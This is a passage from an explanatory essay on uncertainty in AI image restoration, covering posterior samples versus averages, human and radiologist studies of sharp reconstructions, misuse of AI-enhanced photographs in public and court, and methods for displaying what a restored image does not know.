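A sample gives a better impression of texture than an average does. Friedman and Weiss compared their posterior samples of noisy photographs with the outputs of leading denoisers and found that the denoisers removed fine detail that the samples retained. Someone who judged a fabric or tissue by the average could conclude that it was smoother than it is. The sample shows the right kind of roughness, even if individual threads are in the wrong places.

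Samples also give correct statistics over many cases. A researcher who counts the lesions in one sample per patient would find 100 across the 1,000 scans, give or take 10. The researcher would find none in the modes, and none in the averages if a lesion must have at least half its normal contrast to count.

This extends to any later computation, because a posterior sample has the same distribution as the original, given the data. If *f* is whatever the researcher calculates from each picture, then

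average of *f*(sample) = average of *f*(original)

The posterior mean guarantees this only when *f* is linear, as with total brightness. For the bell-curve signal used earlier, the true average square is 1. Samples give 1, but posterior means give 0.5.

The same property matters for how restored pictures represent groups. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proposes that, for each degraded picture, the outputs should show each group as often as the possible originals belong to it. It proves that posterior sampling achieves this, and that no other method can without being told what the groups are. In tests on cats and dogs, an earlier method called PULSE was biased towards whichever animal was in the majority. In one test it got almost all the cats wrong but only a few dogs, and in another it got almost all the dogs wrong and no cats. When the experimenters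 shrank the pictures to a single pixel, leaving effectively no information, posterior sampling produced cats or dogs at random, while PULSE was still biased towards the majority.

However, samples with fair proportions can still misrepresent individuals. If a picture leaves a 10% chance that its subject belongs to a minority, sampling depicts only one in ten minority members correctly. That is better for them than the mode, which depicts none correctly, but sampling also misrepresents one in ten majority members.

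The benefits for statistics are similarly limited, because a patient has only one scan, and a doctor can't tell from its realistic texture which parts the program invented. If two doctors independently restored the scan with the 10% chance of a lesion, their samples would disagree about the lesion 18% of the time. The researcher counting lesions doesn't need random samples either, if the program can report probabilities. Adding up 1,000 probabilities of 0.1 gives exactly 100, without the random error of about 10 that sampling would add.

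### Why a known loss favours one best output

Decision theory compares outputs by their *loss*, a number that represents how bad it is to return a certain output when a certain original is true. Let *L*(*a*) be the expected loss of output *a* under the posterior. If a program returns each output with probability *q*(*a*), its expected loss is

Σ *q*(*a*) × *L*(*a*)

The expected loss of a random draw is a weighted average of the losses of the individual outputs, so it can't be smaller than the smallest of them. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) makes the general point that expected utility is linear in the probabilities of the actions, so one of the best policies is always deterministic. A random draw can match the best single output only if everything it might return is equally good.

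If all mistakes are equally bad, the best output for the digit is the 5. For the lesion, the best output depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose an unnecessary follow-up examination counts as a loss of 1, and the doctor orders a follow-up whenever the picture shows a lesion.

| Policy | Expected cost if a missed lesion costs 5 | Expected cost if a missed lesion costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
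| Never follow up, as the mode suggests | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Always follow up | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Follow up when a sample shows a lesion | 0.54 | 1.89 |

Following up is worthwhile if missing a lesion is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary examination. Relying on the sample is never the best policy above or below that threshold, because it sends a random tenth of the patients for examination.

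Different losses can also require different pictures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lesion is present, and the program must choose how strongly to draw it, from 0 for no lesion to 1 for full contrast. The best choice is 0.1 (the mean) under squared error and 0 (the median) under absolute error. If the loss penalises showing too little 20 times as heavily as showing too much, the best choice is 1, a full lesion that probably isn't there. A reader who took any of these pictures at face value would not learn that the chance is 10%.

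Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that judgements of forecasts can go badly wrong when nobody states the loss in advance. He simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters. A statistician who knew how the price arose always forecast its true mean, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had the lowest absolute error (0.96, against the statistician's 0.97) and the optimist had the lowest relative error (0.87, against the statistician's 0.97). When a forecaster with the statistician's knowledge chose each forecast to suit the measure, absolute error fell to 0.86 and relative error to 0.75, and nobody did better on any measure. Gneiting concludes that asking for a "best" forecast is meaningful only if the forecaster knows the loss or which summary to report, such as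 the mean.

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) lists some situations where acting at random makes sense. Working out the best action may take too much computation, an agent may have limited memory, or it may be playing against an opponent who could exploit a predictable choice. The first can apply to restoration, since drawing one sample from a diffusion model takes much less computation than averaging many. But saving computation doesn't make the sample a better guide for the person who sees it.

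### When the loss is unknown

A developer usually doesn't know what each user will do with an output. Suppose one doctor considers a missed lesion 20 times as bad as an unnecessary examination, and another considers it 5 times as bad. If both are told that the probability of a lesion is 10%, the first can work out that she should order the examination and the second that he shouldn't. A single crisp picture, taken at face value, would lead both to the same decision, and the average doesn't distinguish a probable faint lesion from an improbable strong one.

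The posterior avoids this because any user can use it to compute the expected loss of any action. For the same reason, Gneiting holds that forecasts should be probability distributions, even though decisions, reporting rules and tradition often call for a single number.

This also explains why a misleading output isn't always harmful. A doctor who sees no lesion in the mode believes that the chance of one is zero, when it is 10%. If missing a lesion is 5 times as bad as an unnecessary examination, the doctor is still right to skip the examination, but if it is 20 times as bad, skipping it more than doubles the expected harm. *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2024) identifies, for each definition of deception, the preferences for which deceiving people and harming them coincide.

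Nobody can look at a complete posterior over images with millions of pixels. Adler and Öktem used theirs to answer only whether the dark spot was real. That is enough for a doctor who has already noticed the spot, but it would not alert that doctor to a second lesion that the average had hidden.

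## What happens when people rely on sharp reconstructions?

The previous section assumed a reader who fully believes a crisp picture, but few experiments have tested what real people conclude from one. In the most direct test, people recognised faces no more often from sharp reconstructions than from blurry enlargements. In another experiment, people stayed confident about faces that were too blurred for them to identify, so blur doesn't reliably make people cautious. Radiologists have mostly judged accelerated scans good enough to use, but have also noticed structures in them that the full scans don't contain.

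### Naming faces from sharp and blurry pictures

Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022) tested this with people instead of software in *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?*, and knew of no earlier study that had. They took photographs of 30 celebrities and shrank 14 of them to 20 by 20 pixels and 16 to 32 by 32. They then enlarged each picture eightfold, once with simple bicubic smoothing and once with a neural network that produces sharp faces. The network was SRFlow for the smaller pictures and GLEAN for the larger ones. SRFlow works much like a posterior sampler, while GLEAN builds the face from features stored in a GAN trained to generate portraits.

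The 135 volunteers included students and police officers. They typed each celebrity's name or left the answer blank, with no time limit. Each of two questionnaires showed half of the faces sharp and half blurry, so nobody saw the same celebrity twice. Velan and colleagues dropped nine people whose answers were mostly blank or jokes.

Averaged across the celebrities, the share of people who recognised the sharp picture was about one percentage point lower than the share who recognised the blurry one (a difference of −0.009). The differences for individual faces varied much more. Sharpening with SRFlow raised recognition of Bruce Willis by 32 points and lowered recognition of Hillary Clinton by 25. With GLEAN, most differences were 5 points or less, but recognition fell by 20 points for Morgan Freeman and 14 for Tommy Lee Jones.

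Some of this variation is probably chance. After the exclusions, 96 people had answered one questionnaire and only 30 the other, so chance would typically shift the result for one face by about 10 points. The gain for Willis is hard to explain by chance, but one or two differences of 20 points among 30 faces could be. One group may also have known the celebrities better than the other. That would distort the results for individual faces but largely cancel in the average, because each group saw sharp versions of half the faces.

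The restored faces suggest why sharpness didn't help more. Clinton's had visible artefacts and looked younger than she was. Jones's looked good, but the eyes and mouth had the wrong shape. Velan and colleagues suspect that these networks make faces more standard, which removes the peculiarities people use to recognise each other. They point out that neural networks clearly help with reading licence plates, where the characters are standardised and have no peculiarities to lose. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it by looking at the faces after they knew the results.

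The experiment is weak evidence about who is misled, because it counted only correct names. A blank and a wrong name were scored the same, although only the wrong name suggests that the picture misled someone. The experiment shows that sharpening added little that people could use, but it didn't record confidence, so it can't show whether sharpening made people more sure of their mistakes. The blurry pictures came from bicubic enlargement, which uses no knowledge of faces, so they weren't posterior means. A true average over the possible faces might have done better. Three of the four authors worked for Amped Software, which makes software for forensic image analysis.

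Earlier studies mostly tested whether sharp pictures looked real. *Multiple Exemplars-based Hallucination for Face Super-resolution and Editing* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2020) restored faces from 16 by 16 pixels using other photographs of the same person. The 51 people surveyed were wrong 37.7% of the time about whether a face was real or restored. About 60% found the sharp version of the method more realistic than a smoother one, although the sharp version had slightly more error. The survey measured how realistic the faces looked, but not whether anyone would have identified the right person.

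### How confident are people about blurry faces?

Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, tested how well people match faces in smoothed images. They showed 100 students and university employees 320 pairs of police photographs and asked whether both pictures in a pair showed the same man. The researchers left one picture in each pair sharp. They shrank the other and enlarged it again with bicubic smoothing to imitate a surveillance image. Half of the pairs showed the same man. All the pairs were difficult, because the team had used face-recognition software to pick different men who looked alike and pictures of the same man that looked different.

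People had 15 seconds to answer "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes". In the certainty score, a definite answer counts as 1, a "probably" answer as 0.5 and "unsure" as 0. The last column of the table shows how often the software was right about the same pairs.

| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's certainty | Software correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
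| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

As the pictures went from 30 to 10 pixels, accuracy fell by more than 15 points, to the level of guessing, while certainty fell by about 2 points. People also spent less time on the worst pictures, about 4.5 seconds compared with 5.8 for the clearest.

The 35.9% figure looks worse than guessing, probably because "unsure" counted as a wrong answer. But with a certainty score of 70.7%, at most 29% of answers can have been "unsure". People were therefore right at most 51% of the time when they did give a definite answer, so they were guessing, mostly without realizing it.

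This weakens the argument that blur protects people from false confidence. It doesn't show that a sharp reconstruction would have been safer, since Merino and colleagues tested none. Their participants also had no training in comparing faces. In an earlier study by Norell and others, which Merino and colleagues describe, forensic experts did become less certain as the pictures got worse, so experience may teach people to treat blur as a warning.

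At 10 pixels between the eyes, the software was right 95% of the time and people 51%, so the blurry pictures still contained information that people couldn't use. A reconstruction can't add information about the person in the photograph, but in principle it could make the existing information easier for people to use. On average, the two networks that Velan and colleagues tested didn't do this.

In *Enhancing CCTV*, 88 people matched faces much more accurately when the experimenters averaged several pixelated pictures of the same person. This kind of average combines information from several pictures, whereas the cautious average is made from only one.

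### What radiologists see in reconstructed scans

Hospitals have a strong reason to accept some reconstruction error, because doing so allows shorter scans. Sick newborns, for example, can't lie still for long, and sedation carries risks for their brains. In *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI*, Arefeen, Levac and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on brain scans from a small MRI machine inside an intensive care unit. They then removed data from complete scans to simulate scanning 1.5 times as fast, and used the model to reconstruct the images. Each reconstruction was the average of five posterior samples. In theory, its squared error is 20% above the minimum, so it is much closer to a posterior mean than to a single sample.

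Two pediatric neuroradiologists, with 18 and 20 years of experience, first rated 18 complete scans and 18 restored versions of the same scans, in random order and without knowing which were restored. They used a scale from 1 (poor, useless for diagnosis) to 3 (good, fit for diagnosis).

| What the radiologists rated | Complete scan | Restored scan |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Freedom from artefacts | 2.2 | 1.8 |
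| Clarity of the cortex | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Clarity of the grey matter | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Clarity of the white matter | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Clarity of the cerebellum | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Clarity of the brain stem | 3.0 | 2.5 |

All the differences were statistically significant except those for the cortex and grey matter. Neither radiologist rated any structure in a restored scan as useless for diagnosis.

The radiologists then compared 36 pairs of slices side by side, this time knowing which slice was restored. In 98.6% of their 72 judgements, nothing was missing from the restored slice, but in 15.3% it contained added structure, usually a slight amount. Averaging should have faded any structure that appeared in only one of the five samples, so the additions they noticed were probably either present in several samples or very strong in one. They didn't judge single samples, so the study can't show how much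 the averaging helped. They also had the complete scan for comparison, which a doctor using the faster scan would not have.

Iagaru and colleagues quote a study of Deep Resolve Boost, commercial software that reconstructs accelerated MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and in 95.7% of the sequences (the separate series of images that make up an examination) it was at least as good as in the standard scan. Yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, and in 27.3% artefacts were more pronounced than before. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions.

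These figures are compatible because a rating of overall quality covers the whole image, while an artefact may affect only a small part of it. Many artefacts may have been obvious or harmless, so the 84.8% is not a rate of false diagnoses. The standard and accelerated images also came from separate acquisitions, so the software may not have caused every difference. Still, the cerebellum and brain stem were less distinct both in this study and in the neonatal one, although the software and patients differed.

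Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations in medical devices* that an error's plausibility matters as much as its size. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices. In one of their examples, a network enlarged a low-resolution CT scan and added two loops of bowel and marks resembling plaque. The additions are evident only when the image is compared with a scan reconstructed from complete data. They also cite a 2024 case report in which an accelerated MRI reconstruction falsely showed separated cartilage in a joint.

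From this they conclude that a new device could harm more patients than an old one even if it made fewer serious errors, because doctors would catch fewer of them. The argument is sound, but they didn't test it on doctors. Whether it applies to a particular device depends on how many errors the device avoids and how many of the remaining errors doctors miss, and both would have to be measured.

Conventional processing can produce false findings too. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) mention that a standard filter used on scans for detecting bleeding can create spots that resemble tiny haemorrhages.

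### Why so little is known about missed disease

Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of accelerated brain MRI and found only 18 that recorded both an error measure and the judgement of human readers on the same data. The share of studies that used human readers fell from 32% before 2020 to 21% from 2023 onwards. Among studies of generative methods, it was 11%. These are minimum figures, because the reviewers took most of their labels from titles and abstracts.

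Error measures are a poor substitute for readers because they average over the whole brain. Suppose a reconstruction erases a lesion that fills a fraction *f* of the brain, and this makes the squared error there *r* times as large as elsewhere. The resulting change in PSNR is

10 × log₁₀(1 + *f* × (*r* − 1)) decibels

A small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres is just under 6 millimetres across and fills about 0.00007 of a 1.4-litre brain. Even if *r* is 100, erasing the stroke changes the PSNR by only 0.03 decibels, whereas replacing the posterior mean with a posterior sample lowers it by 3 decibels. A developer who compared two systems by PSNR would therefore not notice that one had erased the stroke.

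Expert readers are also imperfect judges of reconstructions. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a contest in reconstructing accelerated scans, six radiologists ranked the entries by how well they showed disease. On a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.46 for scans using a quarter of the data and 0.39 for scans using an eighth. It was higher, at 0.78, in a third part of the contest, and the organisers reported that it rose as the entries' scores on SSIM, a standard measure of similarity, moved further apart. Experts evidently agree much more about large differences in quality than about small ones, so a verdict from two or three readers needs some caution.

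In the most useful studies, radiologists make a diagnosis from the reconstructed images. In one that Mai and colleagues describe, 66 patients had both a two-minute scan, reconstructed with machine learning, and a ten-minute scan. Two neuroradiologists reached the same main diagnosis from both scans in 65 cases. In the other case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The reconstruction may not have been the cause, because the fast scan also used thicker slices, which can hide small spots. With so few patients, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 8%.

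Evidence that smooth images hide disease is similarly thin. Mai and colleagues list the loss of faint structures through smoothing as one of four recurring failures but don't estimate how often it happens. Granstedt and colleagues consider smoothing the more manageable risk, because a radiologist who thinks a conventional filter has over-smoothed a lesion can switch the filter off. But if too little of the lesion remains to attract attention, the radiologist has no reason to look again, just as with an invented patch of healthy tissue.

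A direct test would give doctors either the posterior mean or a single posterior sample for the same patients, then record their diagnoses and how confident they were. None of these studies did that. Claims that averages cause more missed disease, or that samples cause more false alarms, therefore rest on calculations like those in the previous section, not on observed diagnoses.

### Altered photographs in public and in court

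In September 2025, the FBI released grainy surveillance photographs of a suspect in the killing of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. People used AI tools to "enhance" them and posted the results, and a sheriff's office reposted one. In one widely shared version, the AI had invented almost all of the facial detail. After the arrest, some social media users doubted that the police had the right man because his police photograph didn't look like that version.

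In January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minneapolis. People who wanted to identify the agent asked Grok, a chatbot that can edit images, to remove the mask from a photograph. The photograph contained no direct information about the covered part of the face, so Grok filled it in with something plausible. In the same month, a senator displayed an AI-altered video frame in the US Senate.

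These cases show that people treat sharp pictures as evidence, at least when the pictures come without an explanation. They are weaker evidence against posterior sampling. General image editors produce a convincing picture on request, but nobody has shown that they produce each possible face with the right probability. They may also change details that the original photograph determines. A good posterior sampler would preserve those details, and running it several times on the photograph of the masked agent would have produced several different faces. The public usually saw only one face, and often was not told that a program had altered it.

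But sampling would not have made the unmasked picture useful for identification. A single sample, even from a perfect sampler, would almost certainly have shown someone else, and anyone who mistook it for a photograph could have accused a stranger.

Blurry pictures have also led to false accusations. Merino and colleagues recount how Detroit police wrongly arrested a man named Williams in 2020 after a face-recognition search. The surveillance stills had few pixels, and no program had sharpened the face. The police rated the stills as poor quality but searched with them anyway. Two programs each returned 243 possible matches. An expired driving licence photograph of Williams was ninth on one list, while his current one, also in the database, was on neither. An analyst chose him from the list and reported several matching features in the blurry image, despite noting its poor quality.

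Labelling artificial images helps viewers, but it can also mislead them. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants judged whether news posts were true. Labels on AI-generated images made them better at rejecting false claims that came with those images, but also more likely to believe misleading posts with ordinary, unlabelled photographs, apparently because they took the missing label as a sign of truth. The study tested generated images, not restored ones, but labelling only some "enhanced" photographs could have the same effect.

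Courts have more control over what viewers know. According to the *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, forensic rules require examiners to preserve the original and document every step of an enhancement. The review warns that deep learning poses new challenges to the validity of such evidence.

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in Washington State, the defendant wanted to show the jury a phone video that a commercial AI program had enhanced. The trial judge excluded the enhanced version because forensic video analysts had not generally accepted the method. He was also concerned that it would confuse the jury and lead to a trial within the trial about how the program had produced the picture.

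## How can an image show what is not known?

If the judge had admitted the enhanced video, the jury would have seen one sharp version with no sign of which details the program had added. A restorer can instead show its uncertainty alongside the picture, using a map of doubtful areas, a range for every pixel, a few directions in which the picture could change, or a set of alternative pictures. Each of these shows only part of the posterior.

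### Maps of pixel-by-pixel spread

The simplest display needs only a restorer that uses random numbers. The restorer runs several times on the same input, and a map shows the standard deviation of each pixel's values, with brighter areas where the runs differ more.

Vuong, Ramanan and Narasimhan (2026), in *FixAnything*, checked such a map against real errors. Their video model cleans up flawed views of a scene that other software has reconstructed in 3D from a few photographs. Across five runs per scene, the outputs were similar for sky and ground but differed for buildings, where several completions were plausible. On scenes reconstructed from six photographs, the PSNR was 25.7 decibels for the quarter of pixels with the least spread (a typical error of about 5% of the full brightness range) and 14.4 decibels for the quarter with the most (about 19%).

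The map therefore ranked the pixels well, but that doesn't show it was calibrated, since the spread could be half the true error everywhere and still put the pixels in the right order. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. For values that follow a bell curve, a standard deviation computed from five draws is typically off by about a third.

A larger problem is that the map shows the spread of each pixel separately. The patient from an earlier section has exactly one lesion, equally likely to be in any of ten places. Each place has a 10% chance of containing it, so if a lesion has a contrast of 1, the standard deviation at each place is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. Suppose a second patient has an independent 10% chance of a lesion at each of the same ten places. The average picture and the spread map are identical for the two patients, but the first is certainly ill, while the second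 has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of having no lesion. The map can't distinguish them because it doesn't show which pixels vary together.

### Intervals and masks with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that turns a rough estimate of uncertainty into a range with a known success rate, called *coverage*. Suppose a program estimates the brightness of one spot on a scan. Its developers run it on 99 scans that they did not use in training and for which they know the true brightness. They take the 90th smallest of the 99 errors as the margin. If the next scan comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. The true brightness therefore lies within that margin of the estimate at least 90% of the time.

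The argument holds even if the program is bad or its posterior is wrong. A bad program gets a wide margin. To give harder cases wider ranges, most methods for images start with the model's own intervals and stretch them all by a single factor, which is calculated from the calibration scans.

When a method gives an interval for every pixel, its guarantee is usually about the share of pixels whose true values fall inside their intervals. If that share must be at least 90%, a lesion that fills 1% of the scan can lie outside its intervals at every pixel without violating the guarantee. Coverage is also averaged over scans, so it can be high for common cases and low for rare ones.

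People also find a picture of interval widths hard to use, because it leaves them to decide how wide is too wide. Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, therefore divide the picture into a part to trust and a part to distrust. They generate several enlargements of a small photograph, compute a smoothed version of the spread, and trust every pixel whose spread is at most *t*. Calibration consists of choosing *t*. For each of *n* photographs with known originals, they find the largest error inside the trusted area. They then take the largest *t* for which

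(sum of the *n* largest errors + 3) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The 3 is the largest error the measure allows, and it stands in for the new photograph's unknown error. With 299 calibration photographs and *α* = 0.1, the photographs' largest errors can add up to at most 27, an average of about 0.09. The method then guarantees that the largest error in the trusted area is at most 0.1 on average over new photographs. A single photograph can have a much larger error. If nine had no error and the tenth had an error of 1, the average would still be 0.1.

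The guarantee also requires calibration photographs that the model has never seen, which is hard to ensure when a model has trained on much of the internet. A model may do unusually well on photographs it has seen, and calibrating on them would then make *t* too permissive. Adame and colleagues prove a limit on how much this weakens the guarantee. If 100 of the 299 photographs had been in the training data, the guarantee would weaken from 0.1 to 0.15.

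In one test, Adame and colleagues measured error by the differences people notice between the output and the original, and the method marked very large parts of the pictures as untrusted. They report that every untrusted region contained a real mismatch in colour, texture or lighting. These regions shrank when the researchers blurred the differences before measuring them. However, blurring also makes small errors count for less, so a false letter a few pixels wide could appear in the trusted area of a picture that meets the guarantee.

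Surgeons need such a mask within a fraction of a second, which rules out drawing many samples. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution*, instead trained a small network to predict the squared error at each pixel of an enlarged endoscope image. They count a pixel as a failure if its error is more than about 8% of the brightness range (22 decibels), and mask every pixel whose predicted error exceeds a threshold. Calibration sets the threshold so that the mask misses at most a chosen share of the failures. These are their results on images from robotic surgery:

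| Enlargement | Failures the mask may miss | Failures it did miss | Share of the image masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 10.8% | 2.7% |
| Twofold | 5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Fourfold | 10% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Fourfold | 5% | 4.6% | 5.4% |

The masks are small enough to use. The miss rates are close to their targets but exceed them in the first two rows. One reason may be that the method counts each failed pixel as a separate observation, although pixels from the same operation tend to fail together and the surgical test set had only 15 videos. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu note that their guarantee holds only for new images that resemble the calibration images. The missed 5% may also be concentrated in one place, such as a single false blood vessel.

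### Directions in which the picture can vary

The posterior's *principal directions* show which pixels vary together. A direction is a pattern of changes across the whole picture, for example "the hat gets redder and the background stays the same". The first principal direction is the pattern along which the possible originals vary most, the second is the one along which they vary most once the first is removed, and so on. The principal directions are the eigenvectors of the posterior's covariance matrix. Every possible original is the posterior mean plus some amount of each direction.

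The blurred digit with a 60% chance of being a particular 5 and a 40% chance of being a particular 6 has only one direction. Let *d* be the 6 minus the 5, pixel by pixel. Then

5 = mean − 0.4 × *d*

6 = mean + 0.6 × *d*

A viewer with a slider could move from one digit to the other and see the whole stroke appear or disappear at once. The directions also distinguish the two patients with ten doubtful places. The pattern "all ten places darken together" varies for one patient but not for the patient with exactly one lesion, because that patient's total never changes.

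Belhasin, Romano and colleagues (2023), in *Principal Uncertainty Quantification with Spatial Correlation for Image Restoration Problems*, combined this description with conformal calibration. They draw samples from a diffusion model, compute the mean and the principal directions, and find an interval along each direction that contains most of the samples. Because the model's samples may spread too little, they then stretch the intervals until they contain at least 90% of the true values in the calibration set, giving more weight to errors along the more variable directions. The guarantee again applies to a weighted share of values, so the whole true picture may not lie inside the region 90% of the time.

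Ranges for single pixels allow many combinations that could never occur together, such as a face in which every pixel has a different tint. Belhasin and colleagues drew pictures at random from such ranges and from the regions their own method produced. The pictures from the single-pixel ranges looked highly improbable, while those from the regions looked realistic. The regions also had narrower intervals on patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The geometric mean of the widths fell from 0.16 to 0.0023 for colouring a grey photograph, and from 0.088 to 0.013 for enlarging a small one. A geometric mean can be small because most intervals are tiny, even if the first few are wide, and the researchers report this pattern in their results.

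A person can use the display only if there are few enough directions to explore. For colouring whole photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, two to five were enough on average. In one example, the first direction mostly controlled the colour of a hat and accounted for 77% of the variation. But even an 8 by 8 patch needed about 11 directions for enlargement and 39 for filling in missing parts, and 39 sliders for each patch of a scan are too many for a person to explore. Belhasin and colleagues also allow a small remainder that the chosen directions don't capture. In the patch tests, the limit on that remainder applied to 90% of the pixels, so a small unusual detail could fall in the other 10%.

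Tomer Michaeli's group found two ways to get the directions without drawing samples. *Uncertainty Quantification via Neural Posterior Principal Components* (2023) trains a network to output them directly, next to an ordinary restoration. *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023) extracts them from a denoiser that somebody has already trained. It uses a property of bell-curve noise:

posterior covariance = noise variance × derivative of the posterior mean

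In the earlier bell-curve example, the posterior mean is half the reading, so its derivative is 0.5. Multiplying that by the noise variance, which is 1, gives the same posterior variance of 0.5. For a picture, the derivative is a matrix that describes how the denoised image responds to small changes in the noisy one. The program can compute the matrix's main directions without storing all of it, and the user can limit the computation to one region, such as a mouth.

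A direction alone doesn't show which points along it are possible. As the slider moves from the 5 to the 6, it passes smoothly through a blend of the two digits that nobody wrote. *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* partly solves this by also estimating the probability along each direction. For the digit, the probability curve would have one peak at the 5 and another at the 6, with a gap between them.

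### Several samples side by side

Readers don't need covariance explained to them to understand a set of samples, because each sample is a complete picture. Suppose the digit is a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. Five draws include both digits with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵, or 91%, so the set is likely to show that the answer is in doubt. It is a much less reliable guide to how probable each digit is, because in 32% of such sets most of the digits are 6s.

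Rare features need many more draws. A feature with probability *p* appears at least once in *n* draws with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives these figures:

| Probability of the feature | Chance of seeing it in five draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 92% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 41% | 29 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 149 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 299 |

If each sample of a scan has a 10% chance of showing a lesion, a doctor who looked at five samples would see no lesion 59% of the time, and might conclude that the patient was healthy.

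Cohen, Bahat and colleagues (2023) found this problem in practice in *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration*. (This is not the Cohen of the entropy bound discussed earlier.) They hid the eyes in a portrait and filled them in with RePaint, a diffusion model. None of the first ten faces wore glasses, but two of 100 did. To measure how common such outliers are, they used kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. It exceeded 5 for about 12% of the masked faces they examined, compared with about 0.12% of samples of the same size drawn from a bell curve.

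They conclude that a small set should cover the range of possibilities rather than reflect how probable each one is. Their preferred method generates 100 samples and picks the first at random. It then repeatedly adds the sample that differs most from those already chosen, until there are five. It compares samples by features that a neural network extracts, such as a smile or glasses. An alternative method favours samples in sparsely populated regions, but it could favour them too strongly. In a test with artificial data, 95% of the points belonged to one group, and none of the 20 representatives came from that group.

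In online tests with 50 faces per task, people judged the deliberately varied sets more diverse than random ones. The researchers also showed people a 101st sample and asked whether the set of five contained a very similar face. People said yes about 60% of the time for both random and varied sets, so the varied sets covered the likely faces about as well as the random ones. A faster version generates only five pictures and makes them differ more from each other as they form. People found these sets more diverse than ordinary ones in 70% of comparisons for enlarged faces and 60% for filled-in faces. They preferred the quality of the faster version's pictures in 63% of comparisons for enlarged faces and 46% for filled-in faces.

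None of these tests asked people how likely they thought each possibility was. A viewer who sees glasses on one face in five could reasonably infer a 20% chance, ten times the model's figure. The exaggeration also grows with the size of the original collection, since 1,000 samples contain stranger outliers than 100 do. Cohen and colleagues can limit this by choosing from a smaller random subset, but the viewer still can't tell which of the five pictures is typical.

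Printing a probability under each picture would fix this, and the posterior trees of Nehme and colleagues, introduced at the start, do so. Their network outputs only the bottom row of pictures and their probabilities. Each picture higher up is the average of those beneath it, weighted by probability. During training, the program compares the true original with the top picture, then with pictures further down, level by level. Because each picture in the bottom row is the average of a group of possibilities, it may be slightly blurred, and a rare possibility can disappear into a group of common ones.

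### Choosing among the samples

Some researchers generate many samples and then reduce them to one. In the 2024 courtroom example, Korkmaz and colleagues had people choose which samples to average.

A year later, *Leveraging Vision-Language Models to Select Trustworthy Super-Resolution Samples Generated by Diffusion Models* (Korkmaz, Tekalp and Doğan, 2025) replaced the people with models that answer questions about images. One model, BLIP, labelled 311 of 324 samples (96%) as a 5 and ten as a 6. Of 65 people who looked at the same samples, 49 (75%) said 5 and 16 said 6. The two percentages measure different things, because BLIP judged each sample separately while each person gave one overall answer. Neither is the probability that the digit is a 5. The samples were also not independent draws, because the researchers had tiled the shrunken digit 18 by 18 in one picture and enlarged the whole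 picture at once.

The next step makes the procedure circular, because selecting for clear 5s will produce a clear 5 whatever the original was. The team prompted BLIP for a certainty score, from 1 to 100, that each sample was a 5, and kept the 28 highest-scoring samples. They then used GPT-4o to choose the five most natural-looking and averaged those five.

Their second example, a house number from a photograph, is more informative. The true number was 45. GPT-4o read the number as 45 in 44 of 100 samples, as 46 in 17 and as 43 in 17. Among 65 people, 33 answered 45, 16 answered 43 and seven answered 46. BLIP found a 45 in only five of the same 100 samples. As with the jury, the list "45, perhaps 43 or 46" would help someone looking for the house more than the averaged picture would.

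On ordinary photographs, the method raised the PSNR from 24.2 decibels for a random sample to 25.9. Most of that gain seems to come from averaging, which reduces error even without selection. The single sample that GPT-4o ranked highest reached only 24.8. The team also reports the highest value on its own "Trustworthiness Score", but it had tuned the score's weights on the picture of the 45. Selection can usefully remove samples with obvious defects, but it cannot determine which of two equally clean digits is true, because the selecting model has no more information about the original than the samples contain.

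### The black hole at the centre of our galaxy

The best-known image published with alternative reconstructions is that of Sagittarius A∗, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration published it in May 2022, using observations from April 2017. The telescope is a network of radio observatories on several continents. Each pair of observatories measures one component of the image at a time, much as an MRI scanner records one frequency at a time. With only a handful of sites, most components go unmeasured. The gas around the black hole also changes within minutes, while the observations took hours, and gas between the black hole and Earth blurs the signal.

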